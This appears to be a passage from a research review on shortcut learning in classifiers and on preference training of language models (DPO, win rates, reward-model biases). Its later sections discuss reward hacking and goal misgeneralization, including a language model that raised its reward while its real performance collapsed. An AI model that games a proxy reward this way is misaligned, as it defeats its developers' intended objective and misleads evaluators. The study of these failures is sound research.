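| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
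| Just Train Twice | 75.2 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 71.7 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 68.8 / 61.4 |
| Damped loss | 79.4 / 70.8 | 78.6 / 74.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| Stitched loss | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |
| Log penalty | 82.8 / 74.2 | 78.2 / 77.9 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |

With group labels, margin control clearly beats the two-stage methods only on Waterbirds. Without group labels, all four margin-control losses beat every competitor on all three datasets. The second result is more useful because someone who has not identified the shortcut cannot label the groups. Margin control also differs from NuRD in this respect, since NuRD needs a known nuisance or a way to expose it.

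The results are averages over only two random seeds, and standard training on CelebA had a standard deviation of 9.4 points, so small differences mean little. In each dataset, more than 75% of the examples have the same label, and the researchers compensated by giving their losses separate settings for each class. Some of the gain may also come from these settings, since the comparison doesn't include standard training with the same adjustment.

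The results of tuning standard training are better evidence for the mechanism. On CelebA, the researchers tried eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and standard training exceeded 60% with only two. The best run used a high learning rate, and its best model had similar losses, and therefore similar margins, in the shortcut and leftover groups. Puli and colleagues argue that the instability of such runs keeps margins from growing. Each margin-control loss exceeded 70% with all eight combinations, although the researchers tuned the loss's own settings separately for each combination.

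CelebA does not have a perfect stable feature. A model trained on data balanced across groups reached a worst-group accuracy of 89%, and many of its apparent errors were on blond people whom the dataset labels as not blond. Margin control still helped, but the usual account could explain part of the shortcut learning on CelebA.

### Other explanations for the same failure

*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), defines *simplicity bias* as the tendency of networks to favour less complex patterns even when all features predict equally well. This bias cannot explain the shortcut in the linear task, where both features are linear. Puli and colleagues add that it describes what networks learn early but does not explain why they do not later switch to a more predictive feature.

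Simplicity bias explains shortcut learning better when the features differ in complexity. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) used collages of a handwritten digit and a small photograph, either of which was enough to predict the label. Networks with ordinary ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, were prone to shortcut learning. Replacing the ReLU with other learned functions steered the networks towards either the digit or the photograph. The architecture therefore affects which feature a network uses, and a theory based only on the loss omits this effect.

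*Gradient starvation*, which Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues proposed in 2021, is a closer rival explanation. Once a model has learned one feature well enough to make the loss small, the gradients become too small for it to learn the other features well. Pezeshki and colleagues derived the spectral decoupling penalty from this theory, so the penalty's success on the benchmarks is consistent with both explanations. Puli and colleagues object that the derivation assumes nearly orthogonal training examples. In the linear task, two examples with the same label and shortcut have an inner product of B² + 1 = 101 plus noise, so the assumption fails, yet the penalty still works. The 2021 proof therefore does not cover this case, though starvation may still play a part in it.

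The theory of *geometric skew*, by Vaishnavh Nagarajan and colleagues, also starts from the max-margin solution. It identifies properties of the data that give the shortcut a non-zero weight even when a perfect feature exists. The 2023 theorem also compares that weight with the stable feature's, which is necessary because a model can give the shortcut some weight and still make no mistakes. A model can take the shortcut without being overparameterized, as in the linear experiment, which had 300 weights and 1,000 examples. But that experiment had only about 100 exceptions to memorise, so capacity still matters when measured against the number of exceptions.

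The most direct criticism comes from Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*. They study linear networks on data that form clusters, with large clusters for examples that follow the shortcut and small ones for the exceptions. If the cluster centres μₖ are at right angles, training with squared error gives the direction of cluster k a weight of size

πₖ‖μₖ‖ / (s + πₖ‖μₖ‖²),

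where πₖ is the cluster's share of the data and s is the average variance within clusters. With centres of length 1 and s = 0.1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.82 and one with 5% gets 0.33. Lim and colleagues also prove that as the penalty in spectral decoupling grows without limit, the relative weights become those of squared-error training. They conclude that the max-margin bias is not the only cause, since the large clusters still dominate when margins are under control.

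The two results are compatible. For labels of ±1, squared error equals (m − 1)², so it too is lowest when every example has the same margin, m = 1. A linear model can achieve this exactly in the 2023 task but not in the clustered data, because the examples there scatter in every direction. As s shrinks to zero, the cluster's share drops out of the formula and the bias towards large clusters disappears. Margin control should therefore work best when the stable feature is clean, and noisy features bring back the problem that the usual account describes.

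Lim and colleagues also report that in a ResNet-18 image network, shortcut labels align better than true labels with the patterns the network learns fastest. This is weaker evidence because they chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions.

### Features that networks learn early

Puli and Ranganath also contributed to an explanation based on learning speed. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) argue in *Beyond Distribution Shift* that a spurious feature does harm only if it is easier for the model to learn than the stable one. They measure difficulty by *prediction depth*, the number of layers a network needs before its classification of an example stops changing. To find it, they classify the example at each layer by its nearest neighbours among the training examples.

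For their main test, they stacked two images, with the spurious one on top and the stable one below. Both predicted the label perfectly in training. They then blanked out the top image and measured the accuracy of a ResNet-18.

| Stable image (depth) | Spurious image (depth) | Accuracy without the spurious image |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (3.9) | Vehicle photograph (6.8) | 99% |
| Clothing (3.9) | Handwritten digit (2.2) | 51% |
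| Japanese character (5.0) | Vehicle photograph (6.8) | 98% |
| Japanese character (5.0) | Handwritten digit (2.2) | 50% |

The same clothing images could thus give the network near-perfect accuracy or be useless to it, depending on what appeared above them. The max-margin theorem does not apply here, because the shortcut has no exceptions for the network to memorise, but learning speed can explain the result.

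Murali and colleagues also propose prediction depth as a warning sign. In a network trained to detect a collapsed lung on NIH chest X-rays, many predictions settled in the first few layers, which is suspicious for a diagnosis that radiologists find hard. Heat maps showed that these layers responded to chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. The network's AUC was 0.94 when the sick patients had a drain and 0.74 when they did not. This clustering in the early layers was visible after one pass through the data, and within two passes on the other datasets, while the usual accuracy curves did not reveal the problem. The method still requires someone who knows the task should be difficult and can interpret the heat maps.

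### Nonlinear networks and the XOR proof

Theorem 1 applies to linear models. In June 2026, LaBonte and Muthukumar proved a related result for two-layer ReLU networks in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Their stable feature is the XOR ("exclusive or") of two input entries, so the label depends on whether the two differ, and neither is informative alone. A third entry is a linear shortcut that disagrees with the label in a fraction λ of examples, and the remaining entries are noise.

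The analysis covers ordinary stochastic gradient descent, with new examples at every step. The shortcut and the XOR feature both grow exponentially at first, but the shortcut starts with an advantage that increases with the number of dimensions d. Once the shortcut dominates, the network classifies most examples with large margins. Their gradients become tiny, and the XOR feature almost stops growing. If λ shrinks faster than 1/log d, accuracy tends to 100% on examples that follow the shortcut and to 0% on the exceptions, even after enough steps for the network to have learned XOR if there had been no shortcut.

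This mechanism resembles gradient starvation more than the max-margin account. LaBonte and Muthukumar describe the max-margin network as the one that uses only XOR, so here the network relies on the shortcut even though the max-margin solution does not. Memorised noise plays no part either, because the network never trains on the same training set twice.

The outcome also changes when exceptions are common enough. In simulations with 100 dimensions and a large enough fixed share of exceptions, λ, some neurons picked up the XOR feature after about 500 steps, while a separate set kept the shortcut. The network eventually classified both groups correctly. A simplified model of one neuron suggests why the share of exceptions matters so much. The XOR feature in this model grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ), which is 0.40 when 10% of the examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are.

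Neither proof shows that the max-margin solution of a nonlinear network favours a shortcut. For such networks, the 2023 explanation rests on the experiment with 200 hidden units and on the benchmark gains, which gradient starvation could also produce. The two mechanisms differ in whether more training should help. With a fixed share of exceptions and a constant supply of new data, the XOR simulations recover if they run long enough. In the linear task, 50,000 passes over the same 1,000 examples did not help.

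## 2024 to 2026: preference training of language models and unintended objectives

Since 2024, Ranganath's group has studied whether the training loss of language models rewards what developers want, a question it had earlier asked about image classifiers. Two papers, both with Zhang and Ranganath among the authors, analyse the objectives developers use to train these models on human preferences, but neither models a nuisance variable. The link to spurious correlations comes mainly from other researchers, who have found that the models that score responses during training rely on cues such as length.

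### How preference training works

A preference dataset consists of prompts, each with two responses and a record of which one people preferred. For a prompt x, y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the other. Training starts from a *reference model*, π_ref, which has usually learned to follow instructions by imitating example responses. A model's probability for a response, π(y | x), is the product of the probabilities it gives to each successive word or word fragment.

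Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two stages. Developers first train a *reward model* to predict people's choices by giving each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer y to y′ with probability σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ is the sigmoid function. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the reference model.

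Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, needs no separate reward model. On each pair it minimises −log σ(m), where

m = β [log(π(y_w | x) / π(y_l | x)) − log(π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))].

This is the same logistic loss as in the group's 2023 max-margin result, but here the margin m measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred response, not which response the model now assigns a higher probability.

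### Wrong rankings that survive training

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi, Zhang, Ranganath and colleagues, 2024) tested many developers' assumption that preference training teaches a model to give preferred responses higher probabilities. It measured *ranking accuracy*, which is how often a model gives the preferred of two responses the higher probability. It compared the ranking accuracy of four models with the accuracy that perfect training would have produced on AlpacaFarm, a dataset that records how many raters preferred each response.

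| Model | Ranking accuracy | Ideal accuracy (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 97% |

These figures adjust for length, because a response's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, which makes longer responses less probable. Without the adjustment, accuracy was only 40 to 42%, partly because people tend to prefer the longer response. All four models are small open models of that time, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

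The ideal values come from a formula for π*, the model that would result from perfect RLHF or DPO on the true preferences. If a share α of people prefer y_w, then

π*(y_w | x) / π*(y_l | x) = [π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] × (α / (1 − α))^(1/β).

The model that best balances reward against closeness to the reference model gives each response its reference probability times e^(r/β), up to a constant. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward between the two responses is log(α / (1 − α)), and the formula follows.

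Even perfect training can therefore leave a ranking wrong. Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference model makes the worse response 100 times as likely as the better one. If 60% of people prefer the better response, the second factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so the worse response is still more likely under the ideal model. If 70% do, the factor is about 4,800 and the better response becomes more likely.

The ideal values in the table are probably too high, because a pair on which all raters agreed counts as a nearly certain preference, even though a few raters can agree by chance. But the gap is large. Across the values of β that Chen and colleagues tried, the lowest ideal accuracy was between 73% and 87%, depending on the model.

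Ranking errors also appear on training data, so unfamiliar test data cannot fully explain them. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. In the Pythia run they present in detail, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the reference model's wrong rankings when its validation loss was lowest. DPO had mostly increased the margin on pairs already ranked correctly.

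The loss explains why. Training starts with π = π_ref, so m is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693, on every pair. The loss is the same whether the reference model ranks the pair correctly or not. If the reference model's log-probability is higher for the worse response by c, the order flips only when m reaches βc, which means that the loss must fall to

log(1 + e^(−βc)).

With β = 0.1 and odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the worse response, the gap in log-probability, c, is 4.6 and the loss must fall to about 0.49. If the gap is 50, the loss must fall to about 0.007. Gaps that large can arise between long responses because log-probabilities add up word by word, and the hardest pairs in the dataset were much longer than the easy ones.

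The training signal also weakens as the gap closes. DPO weights each pair's gradient in proportion to σ(−m), which falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.007 at m = 5, where a log-probability gap of 50 would close. At m = 2, the loss on that pair has already fallen to 0.13, but the model still favours the worse response by 30 in log-probability.

In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) define *contextual preference accuracy* as how often training shifts the odds towards the preferred response, compared with the reference model. A shift from 100 to 1 against the preferred response to 10 to 1 against it counts as a success. They prove that this accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most the square root of twice the excess loss. The guarantee is loose, since an excess loss of 0.02 still allows a shortfall of 20 percentage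 points, but it suggests that low ranking accuracy is largely a result of what DPO measures. Chen and colleagues had considered almost the same quantity but preferred ranking accuracy, because users receive responses sampled from π, not from the ratio of π to π_ref.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) proposed a more practical response in *FocalPO*. They reasoned that if DPO rarely corrects the pairs that a model gets wrong, it should give those pairs less weight. They multiply the loss on each pair by p^γ, where p = σ(m), the probability that the model implicitly gives to the human choice. On Llama 3 Instruct 8B, this raised the win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark from 47.5% to 49.8%, and on Arena-Hard from 33.1% to 34.6%. The reweighting is slight. With their setting of γ = 0.05, a pair with p = 0.1 keeps 89% of its loss. It also does not target the wrong rankings that Chen and colleagues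 counted, because p starts at 0.5 for every pair, including those where the reference model favors the wrong response by 100 to 1.

### Why win rate is the measure that fits the data

Chen and colleagues had not proposed ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and pointed out that a model could classify pairs very well and still write badly. They also compared ranking accuracy with *win rate*, which is how often a judge (here GPT-4) prefers a model's own responses to a competitor's. Both rose early in DPO training. Later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising, even though the loss on test data was still improving.

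In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) ask which evaluations of a language model preference data can justify. They set two conditions. An evaluation must respect preferences, so that against the same competing response to the same prompt, a response that people prefer more often scores higher. It must also respect prevalences, which means that prompts and responses count in proportion to how often they occur, including how often the model itself produces each response. They prove that only one family of evaluations meets both conditions:

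E_x E_{y∼π} E_{y′∼π′} [h(P(y is preferred to y′ | x))],

where π′ is the competitor and h is an increasing function. If h leaves the probability unchanged, the result is the ordinary win rate.

This argument also rules out ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Ranking accuracy counts pairs in the dataset even if the model would almost never write either response. A model could rank two responses correctly by giving them probabilities of 10⁻⁴⁰ and 10⁻⁴⁵, and still produce nonsense nearly all the time.

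RLHF belongs to the family. If h converts a probability to log-odds, then under the Bradley–Terry model the expression inside the average is r(x, y) − r(x, y′). The competitor's term, r(x, y′), is fixed, so maximising the average is the same as maximising expected reward.

If the penalty for moving away from the reference model is ignored, methods that optimise a win rate directly have two theoretical advantages. Improving their objective improves the win rate, and reaching the objective's best value gives the best win rate. Zhang and Ranganath prove that DPO and fine-tuning on preferred responses lack these advantages.

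Fine-tuning on preferred responses trains the model to imitate the preferred response y_w and ignores the rejected response y_l. If the reference model wrote both responses, and everyone ranks all possible responses the same way, without ties, then a perfect imitator produces the better of two draws from the reference model. It beats a third draw two-thirds of the time, because each of the three draws is equally likely to be the best. A model that always gave the best possible response would win almost every time.

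*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) uses a small example to show that lowering the DPO loss can make responses worse. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the model has a single adjustable weight, so it can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. With 10 comparisons of each pair, DPO gave the second and best response a probability of 0.48, and the average reward was 1.17. When 50 of 60 comparisons were between the first and third responses, the best response's probability fell to 0.21, the lowest of the three, and the average reward fell to 0.895, below the 1 that equal probabilities would have earned. A real language model has far more adjustable weights than the one in this example.

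Direct win-rate optimisation still did worse in practice than its theory suggests. Zhang and Ranganath's experiments with Pythia 2.8B suggest that this is because win rates are hard to optimise. The amount by which a training run improved its objective was a better predictor of performance than choices about the objective. A win rate depends on the model's own responses, so training has to estimate how to change the weights from samples of those responses, and these estimates are noisy. DPO avoids this problem by learning from a fixed dataset. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend either bringing methods such as DPO closer to win-rate optimisation or finding better ways to optimise win rates.

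*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) also argues that win rate is often the more natural objective. It studies best-of-N, which samples N responses from a model and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. Best-of-N is optimal for win rate among methods that sample and score responses, but it can still exploit errors in the reward model.

A win rate also depends on whose preferences are counted. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) note that standard methods fit a single preference model to users who disagree, so the result may not satisfy users even on average. A single score per response also cannot represent every pattern of preferences. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 69% must then prefer A to C. If only 60% do, no set of scores fits all three percentages.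 Wills and colleagues prove that a larger model cannot remove the resulting error.

### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralization

AI alignment researchers study how a system can come to pursue something its designers did not intend, for example through *reward hacking*. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a robot that is rewarded for cleaning up messes and creates more messes to clean. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, formally define it as optimising an imperfect proxy reward in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Across all randomised policies, this holds only if either the proxy or the true reward is constant. Nearly every imperfect proxy can therefore be hacked in principle, although the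 theorem does not establish how often training will lead to hacking.

Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is correct. Shah, Varma and colleagues define it in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) as a failure in which a system competently pursues an undesired goal that gave good results in training but gives bad results in new situations. In the best-known demonstration, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent learned a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end.

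As with the cow and the grass, the training data cannot show whether the designers meant the coin or the end of the level. But a classifier that relies on grass only mislabels a cow on snow, while the game agent still jumps over obstacles skilfully on its way to the wrong place. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses this difference to separate goal misgeneralization from ordinary incompetence. It points out that better planning can make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent then pursues the wrong goal more effectively. The group's experiments on photographs and X-rays show which features training selects, but they do not show that a model has goals.

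Reward hacking also differs from ordinary shortcut learning in what causes the data to shift. In the nuisance framework, the cause is external, such as a move to a new hospital. In reward hacking, the optimisation causes the shift, because the system searches for outputs that score well and ends up where the reward is least accurate. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes this for rewards learned from preferences, which can have a low error on test data and still produce bad behaviour once an agent optimises them.

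The group's comments on safety are brief. In one paragraph of their paper, Chen and colleagues write that it is difficult to make language models follow even the preferences in their training data. They also warn of harmful feedback loops when models with poor rankings judge other models or help to improve themselves. The paragraph does not mention shortcuts or goals.

### Reward models that take shortcuts

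Reward models are the most direct link between shortcut learning and preference training. A reward model is a classifier trained on labelled pairs with a cross-entropy loss, so it can learn shortcuts like any other classifier. Its scores then become the language model's objective. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes reward hacking as optimising for spurious correlations in the reward model. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats reward modelling as a causal problem, with confounding from differences between users.

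A result by Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, suggests how such a shortcut can arise. If preferred and rejected responses are independent of each other given the prompt, the Bradley–Terry score is

r(x, y) = log(p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)),

where p₊ and p₋ are the distributions of preferred and rejected responses. The score thus rewards whatever is more common among preferred responses. If those are usually longer, a long response can score well even when length was not the reason that people preferred the others.

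*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, by Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), comes closest to the nuisance framework. They divide the hidden factors behind a response into spurious and non-spurious ones, and prove that a model can recover the non-spurious ones if the data include a measure of the spurious attribute, such as length. Without that measure, they rely on differences between raters and assume that no spurious factor influences every rater. If all raters are biased toward long answers, the method cannot distinguish that bias from a genuine preference, so it also needs knowledge from outside the data.

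In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured such biases in five reward models. To test for length bias, they generated three answers to school mathematics problems: a short correct one (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a long correct one (477 words). A reward model should prefer either correct answer to the incorrect one equally often. An older model, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when comparing the short correct answer with the incorrect one, but usually chose the long correct answer. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short incorrect answer to a long correct one. All five models also favoured confident wording. When the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

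Fein and colleagues correct some of these biases without retraining. For length, they subtract the model's average internal representation of short answers from that of long ones, then remove the resulting direction from the model's representation before it computes a score. This method reduced biases towards length, confidence and answer position, but not biases towards flattery of the user or the style of particular language models. Like the group's correction for known nuisances, it requires someone to identify the bias first.

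Stronger models seem to rely less on such cues. Some recent reward models write out their reasons before they give a verdict. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, measured how often a correct verdict came with the wrong reasons, such as choosing a sympathetic reply because it used bullet points. These are some of their results on the HelpSteer3 benchmark, with models from 2025:

| Model | Correct verdicts | Share of those with wrong reasons |
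|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 72.8% | 44.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-chat | 75.9% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5-chat | 77.5% | 20.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 thinking | 79.9% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 76.0% | 11.7% |

These models differ in their reasons but hardly at all in their verdicts. The trend has exceptions. For example, the version of DeepSeek-V3.2 that reasons at length did worse than the chat version on all three benchmarks. The measure is also imperfect, because Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the other models' reasons matched them, although Lai and colleagues checked its judgements against human ones. The reasons a model writes also may not have determined its verdict.

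Lai and colleagues trained copies of the same language model with two reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. The two have nearly the same verdict accuracy, but RRM-32B gives wrong reasons more often. The copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the copy trained with RRM-32B earned steadily higher rewards as its performance on other tests collapsed. Two reward models are too few to establish that the wrong reasons caused the collapse, but the pattern is what reward hacking would produce.

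Training a reward model only on whether its verdicts are right can make its reasons worse. Such training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. When Lai and colleagues rewarded the model only if both the verdict and the reasons were right, accuracy reached 76.3% and that share fell to 29.2%.
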